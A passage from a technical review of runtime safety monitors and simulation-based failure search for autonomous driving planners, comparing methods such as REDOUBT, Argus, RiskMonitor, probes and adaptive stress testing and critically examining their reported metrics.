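*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds two tests to a trained planner without changing the planner. One uses a density model to measure how unusual the planner's latent representation of a scene is. The density model learns to move points gradually from a simple known distribution to the region where the representations of the training scenes lie. Running this movement backward from a new scene's representation gives its likelihood.

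The other test estimates the chance that the planned path will cause an at-fault collision or leave the drivable area. To create training labels without recorded crashes, Wang, Zhou and colleagues cover the car's shape with circles and measure how far each circle's center is from obstacles and road edges. A path gets a penalty wherever that distance is less than the circle's radius, and paths with a high enough penalty are labeled as violations. Both tests also use the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. REDOUBT treats a situation as safe only if the scene is familiar and the decision is certain.

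The tests used four planners on nuPlan. The rarer half of nuPlan's scenario types, about 5% of the data, counted as unfamiliar. In closed-loop tests with reacting traffic, the method's average AUROC was 0.82 for unfamiliar scenes, 0.76 for at-fault collisions and 0.79 for leaving the drivable area. The best rival methods scored 0.76, 0.66 and 0.67.

Those are clear improvements, but the alarms would be hard to act on. To catch 95% of at-fault collisions, the monitor would have to flag 58% of the runs that had no at-fault collision. If it accepted 95% of the familiar scenes, it would also accept 61% of the unfamiliar ones.

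The combined system caught 90.5% of "potential unsafe scenarios", compared with 55% and 66% for two rival methods. However, this category includes every unfamiliar scene, even those the planner drove through without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation made up about 12% of the catches, while violations in familiar scenes made up just over 1%. The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the combined system, which matters because an alarm that always sounded would catch 100%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest using REDOUBT as supplementary information.

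It is also unclear how much the latent representation adds. For a different planner, Advani and colleagues predicted errors better from the ego vehicle's motion, driving command and planned path than from the planner's latent representation.

### Argus: taking over from the driving model

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, built a monitor that also takes control. It watches for collisions, missed stop signals and *stalling*, which means stopping for no valid reason. The process has four steps:

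1. A separate network, BEVFormer, builds a map of the surroundings from the camera images.
2. Simple motion models project the planned path and all other road users three seconds ahead. The monitor gradually enlarges each vehicle's outline to allow for errors in these projections.
3. The monitor records a hazard if the outlines overlap and the predicted collision is not moving further into the future. It takes over when enough recent checks find a hazard, four out of five in the chosen setting.
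4. A rule-based driver steers around fixed obstacles and adjusts its speed as if every hazard were a vehicle ahead. It returns control after 20 clear checks in a row.

Argus was tested on three end-to-end models in the CARLA simulator. The table gives averages over the 220 Bench2Drive routes. For the last column, Argus received the simulator's true scene instead of BEVFormer's map.

| Measure | No monitor | Argus | Argus with true scene |
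|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a violation | 15% | 37% | 45% |
| Collisions per kilometer | 9.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Argus more than doubled the success rate and halved the collision rate without changing the driving model. The advertised 150% gain in driving score is less informative because it averages a 54% gain on these routes with a 247% gain on 20 longer ones, where the models scored below 1 out of 100 on their own and at most about 2 with Argus. Across all the routes, takeovers had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.64, so about one in three was unnecessary.

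In a smaller test with one model on ten routes, removing the enlargement of the outlines reduced success from 60% to 40%, because Argus missed hazards. Making the outlines much larger reduced it to 20%, because Argus took over too often.

The formal safety guarantee from Wang, Lu and colleagues assumes accurate perception and an accurate model of the vehicle's dynamics. Their rule-based driver brakes at 20 meters per second squared, more than twice what the Volvo in the Tempe crash could achieve, so a real car would need different settings. Each check also takes about 0.37 seconds, mostly to build the map. A simulator can pause during the checks, but a real car would keep moving for the almost 1.5 seconds that four checks take.

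### Commands that are safe now but ruin the trip

A car can be in no danger of a collision and still be heading for a closed road. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, check for this kind of failure. They define a mission by its required checkpoints, goal, restricted areas and remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, their monitor predicts the next few steps and rejects the command if any step would be unsafe or make the mission impossible. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

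The monitor was tested in a simple highway simulator by injecting faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted area, in 108 runs per method.

| Method | Missions completed | Runs with a mission fault detected |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% |
| Collision-focused safety monitor (Simplex) | 44% | 0% |
| Check of the current mission state only | 44% | 41% |
| Mission-level prediction | 73% | 59% |

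The collision-focused monitor never detected a mission fault because it did not check for one. Checking only the current state (third row) detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often reacted too late. Looking four steps ahead worked much better than looking one step ahead (72% against 52%), and looking further than that hardly helped.

In fault-free runs, the monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands at four steps, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This variation makes the 8% figure uncertain. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one-sixth, so there were probably only about six runs per setting.

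The fallback controller was the main limitation. It activated in all 30 remaining failed missions but did not prevent them from failing, and 24 of those missions involved a driving-safety failure. Tsai and Hariri conclude that recovery was a bigger problem than detection, although detection was late or absent in nine of the 30.

Waymo's cars failed this way when they entered closed freeway lanes. A mission-level check could have rejected those paths if its list of restricted areas, which was always correct in the simulator, had included the closures.

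### When the scene is wrong

Errors in the perceived scene can make any of these checks wrong. If perception misses a parked truck, RSS does not calculate a safe distance to it and reachability analysis does not compute where it could move, so both can approve a path that hits the truck.

The objection is weaker for errors in prediction. In Tempe, Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg but expected her to stand still or continue along the next lane. A reachable set covers everywhere she could go, whatever the software predicts. At a walking speed of 1.5 meters per second, she could cover almost 4 meters in the last 2.6 seconds before the crash, so the set could have extended into the car's lane. But engineers would lose that protection if they trimmed the set by assuming that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks.

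Verification can also account for some measurement errors, as Pek, Koschi and Althoff show in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. If a position could be wrong by half a meter, the reachable set can start half a meter wider on every side. This works only for objects that perception has detected and only if the error stays within the assumed limit. In the simulations of *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019), the computed sets contained the vehicle's real path at 92% to 99% of time steps, depending on the settings, and 92% would be far too low for a guarantee.

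To guard against missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect everything. Their target is one fatality per billion hours, and they calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test for it if the systems fail independently. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that camera and lidar detectors do not fail independently.

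Learned monitors have this problem too. Seo and colleagues warn that safety filters built on a learned model of the world can classify unfamiliar dangers as safe with high confidence. REDOUBT is meant to flag unfamiliar scenes, but it relies on the planner's encoder, which may give an unfamiliar object much the same representation as a familiar one.

In the Argus experiment, replacing BEVFormer's map with the true scene prevented only another 0.7 collisions per kilometer, and 4.1 remained. Most of the remaining collisions must have had causes other than scene errors, such as poor motion forecasts, late takeovers or the rule-based driver itself. Perception errors may matter more on real roads, where images are less predictable than in a simulator. Still, a check can prevent many planning failures even when it receives an imperfect scene.

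Checking the path against a scene from a different source than the planner's would help. Argus partly does this by building its own map, but it can still miss anything the cameras fail to capture. With a lidar grid like the one Buerkle and colleagues tested, the check could reject a path through occupied space even when the planner's object list shows nothing there.

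## Warning signals in end-to-end driving models

When a single trained network drives the car, a monitor can use the camera images, the car's speed and steering, the navigation command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, all of which are available outside the network. It can also read the network's internal, or latent, representation, which many research models divide into *tokens*. Each token is a list of a few hundred numbers representing one thing, such as a nearby car, a stretch of lane or the ego vehicle's intended movement.

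The tokens seem to hold more information than the planned path, which may consist of only a dozen numbers. If the network gives almost equal weight to overtaking a cyclist and waiting behind, the tokens may show that, while the path contains only the option the network chose.

Some driving models also reason in written language before they choose a path, which gives a monitor another output to check. The monitor can look for mismatches, such as a model that writes "yielding to the cyclist" but plans a path that maintains the car's speed. A match is only weak reassurance, because the model may not have chosen the path for the reason it wrote down.

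### Predicting when a human will take over

Early methods did not use signals from inside the driving network. In the doctoral thesis *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, which builds on papers from 2020 and 2021, Kuhn (2022) treated the whole car as a black box and tried to predict when a human would have to take over. The data came from BMW prototypes that had driven around Munich for six months with a safety driver on board. The recordings contained more than 2,500 takeovers, some started by the driver and some by the car's safety system. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each takeover, added an equal number of ten-second stretches of ordinary driving, and trained networks to tell the two apart from three seconds of data.

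| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, steering angle, acceleration and turning rate | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Front-camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

Seven seconds before a takeover, the combined monitor already predicted more than 86% of them, with a false-positive rate below 15%.

Kuhn used planned paths because a car's plans can change before its movement does. The prototypes made a new three-second plan ten times a second. In one recording, the car kept planning a lane change to the left, each time with a sharper turn, but never changed lanes. It then planned to stop, and the safety driver took over. Planned paths predicted takeovers better than the car's movement did four to seven seconds ahead, while movement was slightly more informative in the last three seconds.

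Researchers call agreement between successive plans *temporal consistency*. A simple way to measure it is to compare where two plans put the car at the same future moment. If one plan puts it 1.5 meters left of the lane's center and the next puts it 1 meter right, they disagree by 2.5 meters. Some disagreement is harmless, because a good plan has to change when a pedestrian steps out. Consistent plans can also be unsafe, as when a model keeps planning to run a red light.

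Kuhn's results probably overstate how well these monitors would work on the road. Half of the test sequences ended in a takeover, far more than in real driving, so most alarms on the road would be false. The test sequences were also fairly easy to tell apart, because the cars drove more slowly before takeovers than in ordinary stretches. The monitor that used only the car's movement made most of its errors on slow ordinary driving and on fast driving before a takeover, so it seems to have partly learned to treat low speed as a sign of a coming takeover. A harder test would compare each takeover with uneventful drives through the same intersection.

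### Predicting the collision loss

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskMonitor, which works from inside the network. During training, many end-to-end planners learn from a *collision loss* that penalizes any planned path that comes too close to where another road user actually went. This loss depends on the future, so it is unavailable on the road, and RiskMonitor estimates whether it would be above zero.

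To train RiskMonitor, Xiong and colleagues ran an already trained planner on recorded drives, saved its tokens and noted which plans had a positive loss. RiskMonitor combines the token for the ego vehicle's plan with the tokens for other road users, giving more weight to those that matter most for the plan, and outputs a probability. A second version also receives the distances between the planned path and the planner's own forecast for each road user. This version adds the highest risk score of any road user, since a collision with one of them is enough for the plan to fail.

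They compared both versions with a simple rule that applies the collision test using only the planned path and the planner's own forecasts. The table gives AUROC and then average precision on nuScenes, where 7.4% to 8.1% of the plans counted as collisions.

| Planner | Rule | Tokens | Tokens and distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 / 0.366 | 0.824 / 0.360 | 0.903 / 0.618 |
| VAD | 0.716 / 0.379 | 0.851 / 0.402 | 0.907 / 0.510 |
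| GenAD | 0.769 / 0.442 | 0.873 / 0.461 | 0.903 / 0.560 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 / 0.475 | 0.876 / 0.460 | 0.908 / 0.546 |

A monitor trained on tokens alone had about the same average precision as the rule. The rule was usually right when it raised an alarm, but it scored 39% to 55% of the collisions at zero, so it could not rank them above harmless plans. The monitor that used both tokens and distances was clearly the best. However, Xiong and colleagues did not train a monitor on distances alone, so the table does not show that the tokens were necessary.

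The word "collision" is also misleading, because most of the events it covers were probably close passes. A plan counted as a collision if it came within a safety margin of 1 meter, and the four planners entered a new one every 26 to 45 seconds. By VAD's own test, its plans collide in only 0.35% of cases at three seconds.

Tokens might help catch collisions with objects that the planner never detected, which made up 11% to 21% of the collisions. At a 10% false-positive rate, the token version caught 13% to 52% of these cases, depending on the planner, compared with 57% to 66% of the collisions with detected objects. The tokens therefore contain some information about missed objects, but a monitor that depends on them also misses much of what the planner misses.

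Xiong and colleagues then had the car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. They tested this in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded scenes and adds a road user on a collision course. The table gives the share of UniAD's runs that ended in a collision.

| Other road user | No monitor | Rule | Tokens | Tokens and distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
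| Stationary | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| From the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The head-on results are the best evidence for looking inside the network, because the rule hardly helped there and using the tokens halved the collision rate. But every run was designed to be dangerous, so needless braking was not penalized, and a car that stopped at the start of each run might also have done well. In ordinary nuScenes driving, with thresholds that allowed one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor caught only 34% to 54% of the "collision" episodes, and Xiong and colleagues do not claim that it is ready for the road.

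### The Structured Representation Probe

A *probe* is a small model that tries to read some fact from a larger network's internal numbers. The Structured Representation Probe, by Liang and colleagues, reads whether the car is about to fail. It learns from failures that the driving model itself caused in a simulator, and it works as follows:

1. The driving model drives the Bench2Drive routes while a program saves its tokens in three groups: other road users, the ego vehicle and the map.
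2. Every frame in the two seconds up to and including a failure gets the label "failure ahead".
3. The probe multiplies each number in a token by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a risk score, ℓ. Each of the three groups has its own set of weights, because the same position in a token can mean different things in different groups.
4. The probe pools the scores of all N tokens into one: g = log of the average of exp(ℓ).
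5. It converts g into a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that number reaches a threshold.

The pooling step handles scenes in which only one thing is dangerous. Suppose nine tokens score −3, which means safe, and a cyclist's token scores 4. The plain average is −2.3, a risk of 0.09, so the average misses the cyclist. The pooled score is 1.7, a risk of 0.85. Adding up the exponentials without averaging them would also catch the cyclist, but it would give a crowd of a hundred tokens at −3 a risk of 0.83 merely because the crowd is large. Averaging prevents this, but it also lowers the risk from 0.85 to 0.37 if the cyclist is one of a hundred tokens rather than one of ten.

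During training, the probe also predicts what kind of failure is coming: a collision with a road user, a collision with a fixed object or a broken rule. Liang and colleagues discard these predictions afterward, but training on them improves the weights. Without this added training, the AUROC on the driving model DriveTransformer fell from 0.833 to 0.793.

The probe is tiny, with 800 to 2,300 learned numbers, and adds at most 2.7% to the driving model's computing time.

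### Results on Bench2Drive

Liang and colleagues used 132 of the 220 routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. They tested three driving models and compared the probe with a temporal-consistency monitor, which measures changes in the car's recent plans and controls. They also adapted the two task-aware detectors built for modular systems, one by Farid and colleagues and the other by Antonante, Veer and colleagues. The table lists AUROC first, then the area under the precision-recall curve.

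| Monitor | DriveTransformer | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Representation Probe | 0.833 / 0.261 | 0.868 / 0.339 | 0.853 / 0.320 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.715 / 0.127 | 0.751 / 0.167 | 0.810 / 0.131 |
| Temporal consistency, trained on failures | 0.791 / 0.231 | 0.749 / 0.218 | 0.790 / 0.257 |
| Adapted perception-risk detector | 0.570 / 0.088 | 0.506 / 0.070 | 0.677 / 0.055 |
| Adapted prediction-failure detector | 0.496 / 0.080 | 0.520 / 0.090 | 0.639 / 0.060 |

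The task-aware detectors scored near chance on UniAD, and one also scored near chance on DriveTransformer. These results are weak evidence about the original methods, which compare a forecast with what then happens, or a perceived scene with a corrected one. The adapted versions instead build their alternative scenes from the driving model's own outputs, so a mistake in those outputs can affect both sides of the comparison.

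The probe scores highest in every column, but it had the advantage of training on labeled failures, which the ordinary temporal-consistency score did not use. The third row of the table, from the paper's supplement, removes part of that advantage by training a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) on the temporal-consistency measurements. On DriveTransformer, this closed more than half of the gap in AUROC. The probe was still the only one trained on labels for the types of failure. When Liang and colleagues removed those labels, the probe scored 0.793 and 0.224 on DriveTransformer, almost the same as the 0.791 and 0.231 of trained temporal consistency.

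So on that model, the probe's lead could come from the extra labels rather than the tokens. The gaps are wider on UniAD and VAD, where the tokens may well help, but Liang and colleagues did not report the same test for those models.

The probe seems to depend most on the ego vehicle's tokens. When Liang and colleagues deleted these from a trained probe on new routes, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.363 to 0.217. Deleting the map tokens lowered it only to 0.358. The ego tokens are also the most closely tied to the planned path, which a monitor can read from outside the model.

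The probe kept working on unfamiliar routes without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.807 to 0.923 on 220 new Bench2Drive routes and 0.769 to 0.878 on 20 routes from another CARLA benchmark. All of these routes are in the same simulator, so the results don't show whether the probe would work on real images.

### When the threshold is fixed in advance

For their main comparison of alarms, Liang and colleagues chose each threshold on the test routes, so that at most 5% of harmless frames set off an alarm. An engineer has to choose the threshold before the drive, so the results below use thresholds fixed on the 44 routes set aside for that purpose. The average warning time counts a missed failure as zero seconds.

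| Driving model | Monitor | False-positive rate | Failures caught | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 5.2% | 43.7% | 0.62 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 4.3% | 60.1% | 0.71 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 5.7% | 76.5% | 1.16 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 4.8% | 55.7% | 0.73 s |
| VAD | Probe | 5.8% | 81.2% | 1.40 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 4.4% | 69.8% | 1.07 s |

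On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency detected more failures with fewer false alarms per frame, even though its AUROC was much lower. The sample is small, and since each route contributes at most one failure to this count, the difference is at most seven failures.

The way of counting also favors scattered alarms, because a failure counts as caught if even one frame in the two seconds before it sets off an alarm. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that flagged 4.3% of frames at random would catch 1 − 0.957⁴⁰, or 83% of failures, more than either real monitor caught. On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency flagged 12.6% of the failure frames, compared with 25.6% for the probe, so its alarms were spread more thinly over more failures. When the probe caught a failure, it gave about 1.4 seconds of warning on average, compared with 1.2 for temporal consistency. Deciding which monitor is better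 on this model would require knowing how many separate false alarms each raised, not just how many frames they covered.

### An audit of internal monitors

Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs the internal numbers, using VAD on recorded nuScenes drives. Under their main definition, a planned path was a failure if it was on average more than 2 meters from the human driver's path, or if it hit a road user the human had avoided. By that definition, 31% of the 5,119 test frames were failures.

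| Information given to the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera features | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the bird's-eye-view features | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and command | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | 0.815 |
| Internal planning numbers | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, command and planned path | 0.900 |
| All of the above except novelty | 0.890 |

Novelty, measured with a density model fitted to the training data, was useless here. The trained probe on VAD's 512 internal planning numbers did well, but a monitor trained on only 24 numbers, covering the vehicle's state, the command and the path, did better. Adding the 512 numbers to those 24 did not help. The probe did beat each of the two smaller sets of outside information, so comparing it only with those would have wrongly suggested that the internal numbers were the best source.

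This means that a small monitor can extract the useful information more easily from the path than from the planning numbers. The numbers cannot contain less information about the path than the path itself does, because VAD calculates the path from them. A larger monitor or more training data might change the result. Advani and colleagues tried one other way of combining the two sources, training a second model to correct the first model's errors, but it gave no clear gain either.

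The comparison may have favored the outside monitor, because it receives the planned path and the failure label depends on that path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with several definitions of failure. The last two in the table depend on data about other road users and the map, which the outside monitor doesn't receive.

| Failure | Internal numbers | State, command and path | Both |
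|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from human path over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways distance over 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Crosses the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The outside monitor still did best for road boundaries and tied for road users. It may do well at boundaries because some speeds and curves are risky on most roads.

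The audit found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images. A probe on the network's internal activations predicted inaccurate maps with an AUROC of 0.780. A monitor that received only the finished map, summarized by features such as lane length, curvature and confidence, reached 0.825. Combining the two gave 0.811. The 95% confidence interval for the change from the map-only monitor runs from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008, so a large benefit from adding the probe is unlikely, but a very small one is possible. Novelty worked better here than on VAD, with an AUROC of up to 0.729.

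### High scores from recognizing turns

The scores for heading errors are the highest in the audit, but they mostly reflect whether the car is turning rather than how well the signals detect bad plans. VAD's heading is often wrong in turns and rarely wrong on straight roads, so the navigation command alone predicts heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, even though it contains no information about the quality of the plan.

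A monitor can reach an AUROC well above chance by detecting turns, without distinguishing the turns that will go wrong from those that won't. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of all frames are turns, and the heading is wrong in half of the turns but in only one in 20 of the straight frames. A monitor that gives every turn a high score and every straight frame a low one would have an AUROC of 0.80. When Advani and colleagues looked only at strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

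An alarm that goes off at most turns is of little use in driving. Kuhn's takeover predictor may have the same problem, since it could partly have been detecting slow traffic. Liang and colleagues did not report scores within a single kind of maneuver, so some of the probe's success could also come from detecting difficult places. This would still be useful, because difficult places call for more caution, but it is a weaker ability than detecting a bad decision.

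### The probe and the audit together

The two studies' results for VAD appear to conflict. In the probe study, a monitor of VAD's internal numbers outperformed the outside monitors, with an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.810 for temporal consistency. In the audit, an internal monitor with nearly the same score, 0.844, did worse than an outside monitor, which scored 0.900.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. The audit was open-loop, and most of its failures were deviations from a human driver's path. The probe study was closed-loop and counted crashes and broken rules as failures, which makes its result more relevant to safety.

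The audit, however, had the stronger comparison, because it included a monitor trained directly on the car's speed, command and planned path, the combination that performed best. Liang and colleagues' outside monitors instead measured how plans and controls changed, or how bad alternative scenes would be. A monitor like the audit's might have narrowed or even closed the gap in the simulator.

RiskMonitor's scores complicate the audit's result. RiskMonitor also monitored VAD on nuScenes, and its label, a safety margin of 1 meter around other road users, resembles the audit's "within 1 m of a road user". The audit's monitors scored about 0.70 on that failure, including one that used the tokens of 32 road users. RiskMonitor scored 0.851 with tokens alone and 0.907 with the distances added. Differences between the labels may explain part of the gap, but it suggests that the audit's probes did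 not extract all the useful information in the tokens. It also suggests that 24 numbers about the ego vehicle are a weak baseline for this kind of danger, since they don't describe other road users. A fairer outside monitor would also receive the driving model's list of road users and its forecasts for them.

Together, the three studies give good evidence that a monitor trained on past failures can predict new ones from an end-to-end model's internal numbers, both in recorded drives and in simulation. They do not show that the monitor needs those numbers. To test that, someone would have to train one monitor on everything the driving model outputs and another on those outputs plus the tokens, then count the crashes each predicts in closed-loop driving, which none of the studies did.

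Until then, it makes sense to start with an outside monitor, which a regulator or supplier can build without access to the network. It should also be easier to maintain, because a speed or a planned path means the same thing after a software update, while retraining the driving model can change what every number in a token represents.

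## Searching for failures before deployment

Several of the monitors above learned from failures that researchers had recorded in a simulator. Engineers also look for failures in simulation so they can fix them before anyone rides in the car. Most search methods treat the driving stack as a *black box*, meaning that a program feeds it inputs and observes what the car does without using knowledge of its code.

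*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals. For each goal, the tester varies a *disturbance* x, such as a sequence of sensor errors or another driver's movements, and a model p(x) gives the probability of that disturbance.

- *Falsification*, in the strict sense, means finding any x that makes the car fail.
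- *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the failing x with the highest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation* means adding up the probability of every failing x.

A developer looking for bugs may only need to find failures, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a car needs to know how likely it is to fail. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating this probability can also reveal individual failures and which of them is most likely, because the process turns up failures and their probabilities along the way. But finding failures, even the most likely one, does not tell an engineer how often the car fails.

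### Why random runs find so little

The simplest method is to draw disturbances at random from p(x) and count the failures. If one run in a million fails, it takes a million runs on average to see the first failure, and about 3 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100 million runs.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 random runs of a commercial truck planner. At that pace, a million runs would take a year and a half, and 100 million 150 years. Engineers can use many computers at once, but they would have to repeat the work for every software release.

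Random search is practical only when the simulator is very simple. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) simulated two cars at an intersection, both driven by a short formula. About 800 million random runs over three weeks produced roughly 5,000 collisions, or one per 160,000 runs.

### Steering the search

A run in which two vehicles passed 20 centimeters apart is a better starting point for finding a failure than one in which they stayed 20 meters apart, but a random search treats both simply as safe. Directed methods use a *cost function*, often the smallest distance between the vehicles, to measure how close each run came to failure. An optimizer can then try a batch of disturbances, keep those with the lowest cost, vary them slightly and repeat. To look for likely failures, it can also penalize improbable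 disturbances.

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. In Warner and colleagues' version, a second program, the adversary, adds an error to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position at every time step. The adversary's reward at each step is the logarithm of that error's probability, so improbable errors lower its total reward. If a run ends without a collision, the adversary receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance the vehicles kept from each other. Over many runs, the adversary learns to cause collisions with errors that are as likely as possible.

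Searches for single failures tend to settle on one kind, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) is meant to find a wider variety. It runs a batch of error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It then repeats the process with the new sequences.

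Warner and colleagues tested AST and DiFS on a scenario in which another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the results below. The last column is the sum of the logarithms of the error probabilities in each collision, so a lower number means less likely errors.

| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability |
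|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 95% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

AST found far more collisions than DiFS, but its errors were much less likely than those in the random runs (last column). If the noise model is right, errors like AST's would practically never occur. AST's failures also resembled one another. DiFS found only nine collisions, but their errors were about as likely as those in the random runs, which makes them more useful to an engineer who wants to know what could go wrong on the road.

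Four of the nine were not the planner's fault, because avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, which the truck could not do. Warner and colleagues count the other five as planner failures.

### From found failures to a failure rate

Neither 95% nor 3% says how often the truck would crash, because the search chose the errors. *Importance sampling* corrects for this choice. If the search draws disturbances from its own distribution q(x), each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

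failure probability ≈ (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures in n runs

Suppose a car crashes only when a certain position error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million runs. If the tester draws errors centered on 4.75 instead of 0, about half the runs end in a crash, and the tester gives each crash a tiny weight to correct for making crashes more common. About 540 of these runs measure the crash rate as precisely as 100 million runs with errors centered on 0.

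Now suppose the car also crashes when the error is just as large in the opposite direction. The true crash rate is then two in a million, but this sampler would almost never draw the second kind of error, so the estimate would stay near one in a million. Nothing in the results would reveal the mistake. A search that concentrates on one kind of failure can therefore make a car look safer than it is.

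Real disturbances involve hundreds of errors per run, which makes a good q(x) much harder to find. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Its tests used numerical examples rather than driving, and did not cover probabilities as low as one in a million.

Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer built their sampler to find varied collisions, and they compared its results with 5,000 random collisions to measure how much it missed. They trained a separate diffusion model for each direction from which the other car could arrive. Between 0.5% and 21% of the generated error sequences caused a collision. The models' coverage of the real variety of collisions ranged from 0.43 to 0.90, where 1 is complete. A faster version produced 1,000 samples in 0.28 seconds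 instead of 25, but its coverage fell to between 0.20 and 0.74.

### Using the planner's own structure

Engineers who can read a planner's code can use its structure to design tests. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner in version 7 of Baidu's Apollo. This planner first classifies the situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light, and each scene has its own rules. Kim and colleagues extracted the 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code, chose 30 that their simulator could reproduce, and combined them with 32 ways another vehicle might behave. A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and maneuver.

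In 20,635 tests, SafePlanner found 520 hazardous behaviors. Kim and colleagues used the planner's internal messages and the state of both vehicles to sort these into 156 distinct cases, which they traced to 15 root causes. This grouping gives developers a manageable list of problems to fix. After the researchers patched four of the causes, the resulting failures disappeared without apparent side effects. In a separate nine-hour comparison, random testing found four distinct bugs, 40% of SafePlanner's total, and none after the third hour.

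Because of one bug, Apollo allowed a lane change only if the centers of the two lanes were less than 3.8 meters apart, but on the test map they were 3.88 meters apart. The car could not change lanes, did not report this and failed to reach its destination. In another case, the car had room to stop for a stationary vehicle but hit it because the software that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking.

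At most 113 of the 520 behaviors were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or failed to complete its task, so "hazardous" covers a wide range of harm here.

### Collisions with a road user the car had detected

A simulator contains the true position of every object, so researchers can check whether a car that crashed had detected what it hit. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) does this for two end-to-end models in NeuroNCAP, the simulator that sets another road user on a collision course. The paper counts the road user as detected if the model found it at least half the time while it was 5 to 35 meters away. The table gives the results for DiffusionDrive, one of the two models, as shares of all runs.

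| Other road user | Collision | No collision |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 27.8% | 65.3% |
| Missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

The model had detected the road user in 95.9% of its collisions. For the other model, SparseDrive, the share was 95.8%.

Even a perfect monitor would have caught only about 4% of DiffusionDrive's collisions if it checked just for things perception had missed. More than four in five of its alarms would have come in runs that ended safely. To catch the other 96% of collisions, a monitor would have to check the forecast or the planned path.

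The figure depends somewhat on the definition of "detected". With a stricter limit of 70% of the time, DiffusionDrive's share falls to 89.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion. More importantly, the test doesn't check whether the model had the road user's speed or heading right, so a perception monitor that examined those might do better. The road users in this test were also fairly easy to detect. Perception errors would probably account for a larger share of failures if pedestrians stepped out from behind vans. Still, the Argus experiment supports the same conclusion, since giving that monitor the true scene prevented few additional collisions.

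### Repairing a model with its own failures

Seyam and colleagues then generated new training scenes aimed at each model's weaknesses. Searching with realistic video would have taken roughly 4,300 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) per model, so they copied the part of the model that plans the path and fed the copy object positions instead of images. The search adjusted another car's steering and acceleration until the copied planner was close to a collision, and a grid of approach angles and timings kept the attacks varied. A separate program searched each attack for an escape path, and the researchers discarded the 15% that had none. Finding 50 scenes per model and rendering them as video took about 100 GPU-hours. They then retrained each model on the escape paths.

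The table shows how often each model collided in NeuroNCAP after retraining on different sets of 50 scenes.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Scripted dangers | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scenes aimed at the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
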